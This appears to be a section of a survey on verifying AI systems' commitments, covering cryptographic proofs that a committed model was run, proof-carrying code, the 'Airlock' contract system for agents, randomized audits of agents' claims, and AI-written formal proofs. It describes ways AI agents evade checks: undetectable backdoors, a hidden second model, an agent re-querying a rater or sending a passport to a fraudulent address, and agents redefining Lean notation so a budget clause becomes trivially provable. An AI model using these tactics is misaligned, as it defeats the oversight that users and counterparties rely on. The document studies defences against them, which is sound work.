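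Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and different software can round differently. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that were only approximately valid, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules in 2026 but acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how the network runs. Gross and colleagues leave the rounding problem to future work. A proof about exact arithmetic therefore covers the network that a committer runs only if someone also bounds the effect of rounding.

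Even with better verification tools, there would be limits on what a checker can learn from a network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, networks can have properties that no efficient inspection will reveal, even with full access to the weights. A checker that finds nothing wrong with a network therefore still needs a proof that covers the inputs for which it plans to rely on the network.

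## Cryptographic proofs that a committed model was run

A company can prove that a particular answer came from a particular model, although nobody can yet prove how a large language model will act on every input. Without such a proof, customers who use a model over the internet cannot check which model produced an answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing, such as running a smaller model, dropping part of a long conversation or reusing a stored answer to a similar request.

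The provider commits to a model by publishing a short fingerprint of its weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced the answer from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof without having the weights, and with far less computation than running the model would take. The provider does nearly all the extra work.

### Fingerprinting a model

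The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, usually of 256 bits. With a good hash function, nobody knows how to find two files that give the same string, so a provider that publishes the hash of its weights cannot later pass off other weights as the originals. Cryptographers call such a string a binding commitment. Unlike a commitment in game theory, it fixes a piece of data rather than how someone will act.

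A verifier needs the whole file to check a single weight against an ordinary hash. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose the provider splits its weights into eight blocks.

1. The provider hashes each block, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four. It does the same again to get two, and then one. This last hash, the root, is the fingerprint.
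3. To reveal block 3, the provider sends the block, the hash of block 4, the combined hash of blocks 1 and 2, and the combined hash of blocks 5 to 8.
4. The checker hashes block 3, combines the result with the three other hashes in order, and compares the outcome with the published root.

Splitting a model's 7 billion weights into blocks of 4,096 gives about 1.7 million blocks. The hash tree has 21 levels above the blocks, so revealing any one block takes only 21 extra hashes, or 672 bytes.

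### Turning the run into equations

The provider also has to show that it used the weights. It records every intermediate number in the run, together called the trace, and proves that these numbers satisfy the equations that define the model. Most of the equations are simple, because a neural network mainly multiplies numbers by weights and adds the products.

Some steps are harder to express this way. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn a model's scores into probabilities. Proof systems usually handle such functions with a public table of inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that each pair in its trace appears in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries.

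Rounding is a problem here too, because the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which hardware adds the terms. The same model can therefore give slightly different results on different machines, and a small difference can change a word and everything after it. To avoid this, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step. The provider has to serve this version to its customers, because the proof does not cover the original.

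Proof systems also work modulo a prime number, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 25 and 122 are the same number, so a provider could claim that a neuron's output was 122 when it was really 25. Solberg's system uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and includes proofs that no quantity is large enough to wrap around.

### The sum-check protocol

Checking every multiplication would amount to running the model again. The sum-check protocol lets the checker confirm a very long sum by asking a few random questions. Lance Fortnow, whose program games discount payoffs by computing time, published the protocol with Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan in 1992.

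Suppose a neuron has the weights 2, 5, 1 and 3, and receives the inputs 4, 1, 6 and 2. The provider claims that

2 × 4 + 5 × 1 + 1 × 6 + 3 × 2 = 25.

Label the four positions with two binary digits, x and y, in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. Two formulas then reproduce the weights and the inputs:

W(x, y) = 2 − x + 3y − xy

A(x, y) = 4 + 2x − 3y − xy

For instance, W(1, 0) is 1, the third weight. The formulas can also be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1, and the checker's questions use the results. All the arithmetic below is modulo 97.

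1. The provider adds the products W × A for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x unspecified, and sends the result, 13 + 3x − 4x². The checker sets x to 0 and then to 1, gets 13 and 12, and confirms that they add up to 25.
2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 4. The formula gives −39, which is 58 modulo 97. The provider now has to show that with x = 4, the products for y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 58.
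3. The provider sends the product for x = 4 as a formula in y, which is 73 + 2y + 7y². Its values at 0 and 1 are 73 and 82. They add up to 155, which is 58 modulo 97.
4. The checker picks a random value for y, say 6, and the formula gives 46. The checker works out W(4, 6) × A(4, 6) directly, also gets 46, and accepts.

Suppose the provider falsely claims that the sum is 26. The true formula no longer passes the first step, so the provider has to send a false one, such as 13 + 4x − 4x². Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two of the 97 possible values of x, so the checker's random choice almost always leaves the provider with another false claim to defend. The same is true for y. The false claim is accepted at most 4 times in 97. Solberg's system has about 2^124 possible values for each question instead of 97.

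The protocol saves no work for a sum with four terms, but each additional round doubles the number of terms it can handle. A sum of about a million products takes 20 rounds, in which the provider sends about 60 numbers.

At the end of the sum-check, the checker still needs one value of W and one value of A. Computing the value of W itself would require all the weights, so the provider supplies it with a proof that it agrees with the published fingerprint. A describes the numbers that entered this layer, which are the output of the previous layer. The provider therefore runs another sum-check on the previous layer, and so on back to the prompt, which the checker already has.

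### Replacing the questions with a hash

A checker who has to ask questions must be present while the provider answers. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir removed this requirement by having the provider compute each question from a hash of everything it has sent so far, which turns the proof into a file that anyone can check later. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) explains that the hash is random enough to serve as a question because nobody knows it until the earlier messages are fixed.

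This also lets a dishonest provider try again in private. If the hash produces a question that would expose a false claim, the provider can change an earlier message and get a new question. In the example modulo 97, a false claim could be accepted after about 24 attempts. A real system has to make success so unlikely that no feasible number of attempts would be enough. In Solberg's system, each attempt has at most a 2^−103 chance of success. That bound includes the effect of a puzzle that takes about a billion hash calculations to solve.

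In Song's system, protecting against retries increases the number of samples a proof needs. The system checks randomly sampled steps of a run. If half of the computation is wrong, each sample has a 50% chance of missing the problem, so 105 samples all miss it with probability 2^−105. Song allows for 2^64 attempts, which raises the total risk to 2^−41. When an outside source supplies the random choices, 51 samples are enough, because Song allows for only 2^30 attempts and accepts a risk of about one in a million. The system draws three groups of 51 samples for each answer.

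### Why the committer's compute must be limited too

No amount of compute would help an opponent fool FairBot(k)'s check. But in hash-based proof systems, convincing proofs of false statements do exist, so these systems are safe only if the provider can't find them.

Possible models far outnumber 256-bit strings, so many different models must share a fingerprint. Finding two that do takes about 2^128 hash calculations, or about 10 trillion years at a billion billion calculations per second. A provider with unlimited compute could find such a pair and then switch between the two models. It could also keep retrying the hashed questions until a false claim passed. When sum-check uses live questions, the 4-in-97 bound holds however much compute the provider has.

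Cryptographers call a proof an argument if it is sound only against a prover with limited compute. They call an argument succinct if it is much shorter than the computation it proves. Canetti and colleagues include the compute limit in their definitions, which specify how long a cheating prover may compute and the highest acceptable chance that it succeeds. They point out that the lock icon in a web browser signals the same kind of guarantee.

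The safety of the assumption depends on the mathematical problem behind it. NanoZK relies partly on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, which a large quantum computer could do. Solberg's system relies only on hash functions, which known quantum methods weaken much less.

### What the proofs cost

In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove runs of language models with up to 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) timed it on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Proving a run took 388.3 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. The table compares zkLLM with later systems.

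| System | Model | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388.3 s | 2.36 s | 183 kB | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | about 22 s | – | – | Yes |
| NanoZK | GPT-2 Small | about 14 min (projected) | – | 83 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s | 18.8 s | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens | – | 18.8 MB | Yes |

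The times are only roughly comparable because the hardware and the length of the text differ. Qu, Sun and colleagues proved a run of a small model on an ordinary processor in *zkGPT*, while the Sable figures come from a graphics processor (GPU) and a text of 4,096 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable for each weight and token.

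With Sable, proving an answer takes the provider 41 to 50 times as long as producing it. Proving 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents at current rental prices. The checker needs one processor core and no GPU. Running the model itself takes roughly 260 trillion operations, or about 43 minutes on a core that does 100 billion a second. But a checker with the public weights and the same GPU as the provider could rerun the model in under two seconds, a tenth of the time needed to check the proof.

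Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because it reveals only that the claim is true.

The whole-number version of the model is also slightly worse than the original. The two give the same most likely next token only 86.3 per cent of the time. For two newer models, the whole-number version scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

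FlashProve, from Anthropic, handles a much larger model and keeps the weights hidden. The model has about 400 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for each token, and the system proves 24 texts at a time. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof with the default settings checks only the token that follows a text, whereas a Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops. Song reports that FlashProve's proving time is 71 to 93 times as long as a standard installation takes to read the same prompt.

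NanoZK makes a separate proof for each layer of the model. Each proof includes hashes of the layer's input and output, and the checker confirms that every output hash matches the next layer's input hash. Each proof is about 7 kB, and many machines can work on the proofs at once. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, so the time for GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, is an extrapolation.

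A checker with little time can verify only some of the layers. Wang suggests starting with those where an error would affect the answer most. When the budget covered half the layers, the layers chosen this way accounted for 9.6 percentage points more of the model's total sensitivity than randomly chosen ones. But the provider must not be able to predict which layers the checker will skip, or it could cheat on those layers.

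### A faster check with a weaker guarantee

Anchuri and colleagues reduced the provider's work from minutes to milliseconds by giving up the proof that every step is correct. The provider runs the model and commits to the full trace with a Merkle tree. The checker then picks a random neuron in the output, one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the prompt. For each neuron on this path, the provider reveals its output, inputs and weights, and the checker repeats the calculation.

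On Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.44 milliseconds. The provider's work is about 67,000 times faster than with zkLLM, but the proof is about 19 times larger, at about 3.4 MB, and reveals some of the weights.

Anchuri and colleagues call the guarantee other-model soundness. It assumes that a dishonest provider runs some other model, from a specified class, and submits that model's genuine trace. If the other model's output is far enough from the correct one, the check passes with probability at most ε. This ε is the sum of two risks:

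- the two models' traces may be too similar even though their outputs differ, and
- the random path may miss the difference between the traces.

Experiments suggest that both risks are small, but no theorem about neural networks proves it. One test compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which has very similar weights. The two produced measurably different numbers in every block of the network, with the largest differences near the output.

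The guarantee does not cover a provider that invents a trace. Such a provider could change a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, and a random path would miss it 4,095 times in 4,096. A verifier would need about 2,800 paths, or nearly 10 GB of proofs at 3.4 MB each, for an even chance of catching the change. The researchers tried to forge traces for Llama-2-7B by adjusting the numbers step by step, and none of about 3.5 million path tests came close to passing. This suggests only that this method of forgery fails, and they leave full soundness for language models as an open problem.

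The checker also has to choose the path live, because if a hash chose it, a provider could retry until the path missed the altered neuron. Anchuri and colleagues suggest using the scheme for repeated audits with penalties. If a check catches a cheat only once in 4,096 times, the fine has to be more than 4,096 times what the provider saves by cheating on one answer.

Song's system gives a full cryptographic proof for each sampled step, so a provider cannot simply invent a trace. It also works with models as companies normally run them, because it accepts small rounding differences. In return, the default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation. Song argues that this is acceptable because common ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, make almost every step wrong. Reducing the tolerance to a tenth of the computation would take 2,073 samples instead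 of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving. Proving is slow even with the smaller sample that relies on outside randomness, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

### Proofs about training

A fingerprint identifies a set of weights, but a checker may also want to know how the developer trained them. Proving this directly means proving every update to the weights. An earlier system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per update for a small image classifier, so a run of 100,000 updates would take nearly three years to prove.

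Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove the result of training instead.

1. An auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's average error in predicting the next token, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The developer proves what the committed model scores on those texts, without revealing the weights.

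The order prevents the developer from adjusting the weights to suit the test. The auditor can choose other measures, such as the difference in error between two groups of people, or how the model handles harmful requests. An unusually low error on a text suggests that the model has memorised it.

For texts of 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. These times cover only the model's main operations, so a complete proof would take longer.

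This method proves only how well the model did on examples that the checker chose, although Liang and colleagues call it a proof of training. The developer could have used any data and any method to produce the weights. The proof is still useful to a checker who has to decide whether to rely on a hidden model.

### Committing to hidden rules

Companies might refuse to play a program game because showing their source code could reveal their costs or their bargaining strategy. Canetti and colleagues, in a paper first called "Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms", show how a party can commit to a mechanism and prove facts about it while keeping it secret. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's reports into an outcome, as an auction turns bids into a sale.

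Goethe once tried to commit to a secret price without cryptography. He wanted to know what a publisher would pay for one of his poems, so he left a minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount.

In their simplest example, a seller commits to a hidden price and a buyer then states the most she will pay. If the price is no higher than that, the seller reveals it and the sale goes ahead. Otherwise, the buyer should learn only that the price is above her limit. The method uses powers of two public numbers, here 2 and 3, modulo a prime, here 23. Suppose the price is 5, out of a possible 0 to 7, which is 101 in binary. For each digit, the seller picks a secret exponent and publishes a power of 3 if the digit is 1 or a power of 2 if it is 0:

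3⁴ = 12, 2⁷ = 13, 3² = 9 (modulo 23).

The buyer sees only 12, 13 and 9. Each is both a power of 2 and a power of 3, so she can learn nothing about the price from them.

Suppose the buyer will pay at most 3. In three-digit binary, every price from 4 to 7 starts with 1, so the seller only has to prove that the first digit is 1. She does this by showing that she knows an exponent that turns 3 into 12, without revealing the exponent.

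1. The seller picks a random number, say 6, and sends 3⁶, which is 16.
2. The buyer sends a random number, say 2.
3. The seller multiplies her secret exponent, 4, by 2 and adds 6. This gives 14, which she sends as 3, because the powers repeat after every 11.
4. The buyer checks that 3³ equals 16 × 12². Both are 4 modulo 23.

The random 6 hides the exponent, so the buyer learns only that the price is above 3.

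Such small numbers give no real security, because 12 is also 2¹⁰ and the seller could later claim that the first digit was 0 and the price was 1. With a large enough prime, finding the second exponent is a discrete logarithm problem that no ordinary computer can solve. The published numbers therefore bind the seller only if her compute is limited, but they reveal nothing even to a buyer with unlimited compute.

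Canetti and colleagues extend the method to any mechanism and to any property that its designer can prove. For example, a seller might offer a buyer a 50% chance of getting an item at one hidden price and the other 50% at a second hidden price. The buyer does best by being honest if the first price is no higher than the second, and the seller can prove this without revealing either price. A smartwatch could do the calculations in their basic examples.

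The same approach could work in a program game, since each program is also a rule that turns inputs into an outcome. A company could commit to a hidden program and prove that it cooperates with every program that meets a stated condition. If the company substituted a program that defected in those cases, it could not produce a valid proof. Others could detect the deviation without seeing the code, so the result that partial transparency adds nothing would not apply.

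But the company first needs a proof that its program has the property. Cryptography can hide that proof and shorten the check, but it does not help the company find the proof, which remains hard for a large neural network.

### What the proofs leave open

Each proof covers only one run, so a provider could commit to a model that defects on one rare prompt, and every proof it issued would still be valid. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint and study the model if the weights are public, but if they are private, the fingerprint shows only that the provider is still using the same model.

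A provider might also generate several answers and send the one that suits it best. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so each answer could come with a valid proof. Solberg prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that the customer supplies. In Song's system, the provider contributes its own number, and Song does not try to prevent it from testing several numbers.

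A cryptographic proof that a committed model was run cannot rule out that the provider is also using another model. A company could prove that its committed model agreed to a deal while a second model, with no published fingerprint, worked against that deal. Song's proofs show that the provider has a valid record of the computation. They cover text from other models, such as summaries of the main model's reasoning, only if those models have fingerprints too.

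To rule out a second model, the checker would need some control over how the company acts. For example, a bank could agree to carry out a company's payment instructions only when they come with a proof that the committed model produced them. The company could then not use another model to make payments through that bank, but it could still use one anywhere that doesn't require a proof.

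## Agents that attach a proof or checkable claims to each action

A bank that carries out a company's payments could demand a proof that each payment follows an agreed set of rules, without having to know which model wrote the instruction. Using a second, hidden model to write the instruction would gain nothing, because the payment would have to follow the same rules.

### Proof-carrying code

This approach began with operating systems. An application can run faster if the system lets it place a small program in the kernel, the core of the system, which has access to all memory. A faulty or hostile program could do great damage there. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) required the program's supplier to prove that the program was safe. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) gave a fuller account of the theory and applied it to programs that mix several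 languages.

1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, which defines the memory a program may read and write and the rules of logic that a proof may use.
2. A fixed procedure turns the policy and the program's code into a statement called the verification condition. If this statement has a proof, the program obeys the policy.
3. The supplier finds a proof and sends it with the code.
4. The kernel works out the verification condition again from the code it received, and checks the proof against it. If the proof is valid, the program runs at full speed with no further safety checks.

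Because of the fourth step, the kernel doesn't need to know who wrote the program or whether anyone altered it on the way. Altering the code usually changes the verification condition, so the old proof no longer proves it. If it still does, the altered program is safe too.

In Necula and Lee's example, the kernel keeps a table in which each user has a tag and a number. The kernel's policy lets a user's program read both, but write the number only if the tag is not 0. One program reads the tag and adds 1 to the number if the tag is not 0. Its verification condition is that the program may read both entries, and may write the number if the tag is not 0. This follows directly from the policy, and checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds. If the supplier deleted the test of the tag, the condition would become that the program may write the number whatever the tag is. The policy doesn't imply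 this, so no valid proof would exist.

Necula and Lee also measured proof sizes and running times for four packet filters, programs of 8 to 47 instructions that select which network traffic an application receives. Their software took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. Checking a proof took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, with a checker about five pages long. The proofs were about three times the size of the code. The filters ran about ten times as fast as filters that a standard interpreter checked at every step. For one filter, the time saved made up for the time spent on the proof after 1,200 packets, or just over a second of traffic on the network they recorded.

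Proofs are harder to find for longer programs, mainly because of loops. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats, and finding a strong enough one can be very difficult. Necula points out that a supplier can make the proof easier by changing the program, for example by adding a test before each use of a list to confirm that the position exists. This makes the program slightly slower but more legible, a kind of change that FairBot(k) also rewards.

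### A proof for each action

Nobody can yet supply a proof of this kind for a large language model. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring a proof about each action instead of about the agent. The agent can be any model, including one that its owner keeps secret or one that is trying to cheat.

The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through a fixed list of tools, such as tools for booking hotels or sending documents. Every request to use a tool must include a proof that the action respects a contract. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the request only if the proof is valid. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message and can try again. Before signing the contract, both parties confirm which software the Airlock is running.

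In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport may go only to the consulate.
- Every hotel the agent books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

An AI model supplies the ratings, using a prompt that both parties fixed when they signed. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee. It pays the fee once the agent proves it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, and the family cannot block the payment. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

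To state what the agent must prove, write C(s) if the records s satisfy all the clauses. Each tool has a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that request i, starting from records s, could lead to records s′ at some point while it runs. The agent sees only part of the records. For every s that satisfies C and matches what the agent sees, it must prove that

D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(i, s, s′).

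The second half covers everything the tool might do, including failing partway through. Without the first half, a request the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because there would be no s′ to check.

The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. Later it tries the Hotel Aurora.

| What the agent must prove | Belvedere, 260 euros | Aurora, 900 euros |
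|---|---|---|
| Total commitments stay within 2,000 euros | True | True |
| The passport goes only to the consulate | True | True |
| The hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 | False, no rating yet | True, rated 8 |
| Result | Rejected | Booked |

After the first rejection, the agent asks for a rating of the Belvedere and gets a 5. It asks again to try to get a higher rating, but the Airlock has recorded the first answer and returns it. Later, an email claiming to be from a visa office asks for the passport. The agent tries to send it, but the request fails because the address is not on the approved list. The Airlock doesn't have to recognise the commission as a conflict of interest or the email as a fraud.

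A simpler safeguard would be a fixed limit of 600 euros per night. This would protect the budget, but it would also forbid spending 900 euros on one night and 500 on each of the others, a total of only 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any safe rule that uses the same information and tool models allows only requests that meet their condition. An agent that can find the proofs therefore has at least as much freedom as it would under any such rule.

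Other work has adapted proof-carrying code to AI agents more loosely. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) uses checks inspired by it when untrusted agents repair data pipelines. In *PCM* (2026), agents attach evidence to the messages they send one another.

A checker with limited compute can avoid the problem of undetectable deviations by requiring a proof of each action. The agency could retrain its agent to cheat without the family noticing, but the retrained agent would still need a proof for every request. But the protection covers only what goes through the Airlock. If the agency already had a copy of the passport, the contract could not stop the agency from sharing it.

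### When the proof comes too late

While the agent looks for a proof, prices can change and other people can book rooms. Between requests, the Airlock therefore runs a control step that updates the records and can correct a problem or end the contract. Each request includes a number n, and its proof must cover everything that could change during n control steps. If the Airlock hasn't accepted the proof within those n steps, the request expires. A larger n gives the agent more time, but the proof has to cover more possibilities.

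Like FairBot(k), the Airlock refuses when it has no proof. But refusing new requests isn't enough if something already running can break the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues consider an agent that rents computers within a budget B. If b is the bill so far, r the charge per minute and h the minutes needed to shut everything down, their contract requires

b + r × h ≤ B.

Suppose the budget is 100 euros, the bill has reached 80, the computers cost 2 euros a minute and shutting them down takes 5 minutes. The Airlock has to reserve 10 euros for the shutdown, so it can spend the other 10 waiting 5 minutes for the agent before the shutdown starts. The bill stays within the budget even if the agent never finds another proof.

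Ciliberto and colleagues prove that once a contract has started, its clauses hold at every moment, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. They assume that the proof checker is sound, the Airlock works as designed and the tools' models are accurate. They have formalised the framework in Lean.

The theorem doesn't show that the method is practical. The travel session is an illustration, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave an evaluation to future work. They want it to measure how long agents take to find proofs, how many requests expire, and how much the whole system costs compared with other safeguards. It should also count completed tasks, since a system that rejected every request would never break a contract.

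*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) reports measurements of a related system, PACT, which checks an agent's requests against fixed rules and needs no proofs. In a test of 100,000 checks, 99 per cent took less than 272 microseconds. On one safety benchmark, PACT blocked 74.7 per cent of unsafe cases, but legitimate tasks succeeded only 39.3 per cent of the time. Its developers found that the system was limited more by the accuracy of its rules and data labels than by the speed of checking. The same may well be true of contracts.

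### Who checks the contract

A valid proof shows only that an action fits the clauses and the tools' models. The parties still have to establish that the models match the world and that the clauses match what they want.

The budget clause, for example, limits the amounts in the Airlock's records. To tie these to real charges, the payment tool records the maximum for each payment before it asks the payment provider to authorise it. The family's spending then stays within 2,000 euros as long as the provider never charges more than the recorded maximum. If the provider could charge 5 per cent more than the authorised amount, a 900-euro booking could cost 945 euros, and the tool would have to record 945 euros as the maximum. No proof inside the Airlock can establish how the provider behaves. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that, before signing, the parties list every such assumption and agree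 who is responsible if it fails.

Clauses can also be accurate but leave out something the user needs. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so every action could pass even if the trip were useless. Their own travel contract has a similar gap. Its goal is a visa and a hotel booking for each of three nights, but the published clauses don't require the three hotels to be in the same city.

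They propose using AI "formalizer agents" to find such gaps. A formalizer would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for outcomes that satisfy every clause but that nobody would want. It might show the family an itinerary with three hotels in three countries and ask whether they would accept it. The family still has to answer, and nobody has yet tested how many gaps this would catch. Standard contracts that experts have already reviewed would help more people, since one review could serve thousands of customers.

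This matters most when one side has less time to read than the other. An agency that uses the same contract every day can learn exactly what it permits, while a family sees it once. A hotel could also exploit the rating clause by writing its description to impress the AI model that rates it. Recording the first answer stops the agent from asking the model again until it gets a better one, but it also preserves a rating the hotel obtained this way.

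### Checking only some of the claims

The Airlock checks every proof in full. A checker with less time could require a list of specific claims and check a random sample. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) study such a system in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*. One agent proposes an action and attaches claims in a fixed format, along with a short explanation. The other agent audits the proposal with probability q, checking B randomly chosen types of claim.

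Suppose that there are eight types of claim, q is 0.5 and B is 2. If exactly one claim is false, an audit includes it with probability 2/8, so the overall chance of catching it is

0.5 × 2/8 = 0.125.

Let V be what the proposer gains from a false claim that succeeds, and L the penalty if the checker catches it. If getting caught also cancels the deal, lying earns 0.875V − 0.125L on average, so L must be more than 7V to deter it. If the proposer keeps the gain even when caught, for instance because the audit happens after the deal, L must be more than 8V.

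Random audits are more likely to catch someone who makes several false claims than someone who makes one. With three false claims out of eight, the chance of detection rises to about 0.32, and a penalty of a little over twice the gain from lying is enough to deter it. A careful liar would therefore make only one false claim.

The checker must also be able to collect the penalty. If the travel agency could lose only its 300-euro fee, these audits would deter a single false claim worth up to about 43 euros. An agency that stood to gain 100 euros from a lie would still profit on average. A proof checker needs no penalty, because the action never takes place without a valid proof.

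### An experiment with a trader and a risk manager

Bańka and Chudziak tested their system with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposed deals and a risk manager that approved or rejected them. The system used four types of claim: the trader's intention, whether the deal was within the risk limit, whether its exposure to price changes was within bounds, and the trader's confidence. Each setting had five sets of 200 deals. About half the deals were borderline, meaning they respected the limits but came within 8 per cent of them.

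When the trader attached no claims, the risk manager approved about 9 per cent of borderline deals if it did no audits and none if it audited every deal. When the trader attached claims, the risk manager approved more than 96 per cent at every audit rate. The two agents' combined payoff also rose.

| Probability of an audit | Combined payoff with claims | Combined payoff without claims |
|---|---|---|
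| 0 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.54 | −0.07 |

Audits can't explain this improvement, because it was almost as large without them. The risk manager had a rule of rejecting borderline deals without claims unless they were comfortably safe, and every borderline deal in the test was within the limits. Attaching claims was therefore enough to get good deals approved. The result shows that a standard format for claims is useful, but not that audits made the claims credible.

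To test whether audits deter lying, Bańka and Chudziak fixed the audit probability at 0.3 and varied the gain and the penalty. The third column of the next table shows the average payoff from lying, calculated with their formula but without the cost of writing the claims, and assuming that every audit catches the lie.

| Gain from approval | Penalty | Average payoff from lying | Approved deals that broke the limits |
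|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.0% |

Bad approvals were rare in all three cases, which Bańka and Chudziak take as evidence that audits deter the trader from lying. But in the first two cases, a trader that maximised its payoff would have lied. The low rates probably have more to do with how GPT-4.1 responded to its instructions than with the threat of an audit. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that another model or prompt could give different results.

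Bańka and Chudziak also varied whether each audit covered one, two or all four types of claim, and bad approvals stayed at or below 1.2 per cent in every case. Audits of a single type found no problems, although 0.6 per cent of approved deals broke the limits. They conclude that a single spot check is enough to deter lying, but an agent that looked for profitable lies would test that conclusion much better.

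The audits in the experiment also used perfect information, including the trader's true intention. A real risk manager could check a deal against a numerical limit but would have no record of why another company's agent proposed it.

### Cheaper proofs

For a long time, the main obstacle to requiring proofs was that they were hard to find. Necula and Lee called their own proof-finding software a toy and considered automating proofs one of the most serious barriers to wider use. AI has changed this quickly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code, then a new coding agent from Anthropic, could complete many complex steps of a formal proof but still needed an expert to manage the project. By November 2026, AI agents had written most of the Lean code behind Duclaux and colleagues' results on program games.

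In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions that Lean can check.

The proofs in the travel example are far easier because they involve adding up payments and looking up a rating, which Lean's existing tools can do automatically. Contracts with more complicated clauses could now be practical too, if an AI system can find the proofs before the requests expire. A better proof-finder can replace an older one without changing the checker. But no method can find a proof for every true statement, so some safe actions will still fail.

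Somebody still has to read the statement that a proof establishes, because a dishonest agent may find it easier to change the statement than to prove it. In Lean, for example, a file can redefine its own notation, so that a line that looks like a promise to stay within budget means "true" and has a trivial proof. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents exploited notation changes in this way. The Airlock prevents this by writing the statement itself, much as Necula's kernel derives the verification condition from the code.

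*ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system in which AI agents write proofs about the timing of computer tasks, takes similar precautions. It keeps a copy of the original file and compares it with the one the agent submits. Outside the proof, the agent may only add imports from trusted libraries. The system also checks that the proof contains only proof commands. These checks sometimes reject a valid proof, but they stop an agent from replacing a hard statement with an easy one.

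Such checks confirm only that a statement hasn't changed, not that it was the right one. For VP ≠ VNP, many experts know the definitions and can compare them with the Lean version. But a new contract between a family and a travel agency may have only two readers, and one of them may benefit from a mistake. If proofs become easier to produce, a badly written contract could even become more dangerous, because an agent trying to exploit a gap in the clauses also needs a proof that its action complies, and AI can now help it find one.

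## Explanations written for a weaker checker

The Airlock relies on formal proofs. For most claims nobody can supply one, and the usual substitute is an explanation in ordinary language. A capable AI system might write explanations that a much weaker system, or a person with less than a minute, can judge correctly. Researchers have tried to train models to do this, mostly on school mathematics, where the right answers are already known.

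An explanation written for a weaker checker usually supports one answer, whereas a commitment also covers situations that have not yet arisen. The explanation can still support a commitment when the question is about one, such as whether a certain program cooperates with FairBot(k). A good argument that it does is also a reason to rely on the program, if its owner actually runs it. A good argument that a model solved one puzzle correctly is a much weaker reason to rely on what the model does next.

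### Prover-verifier games

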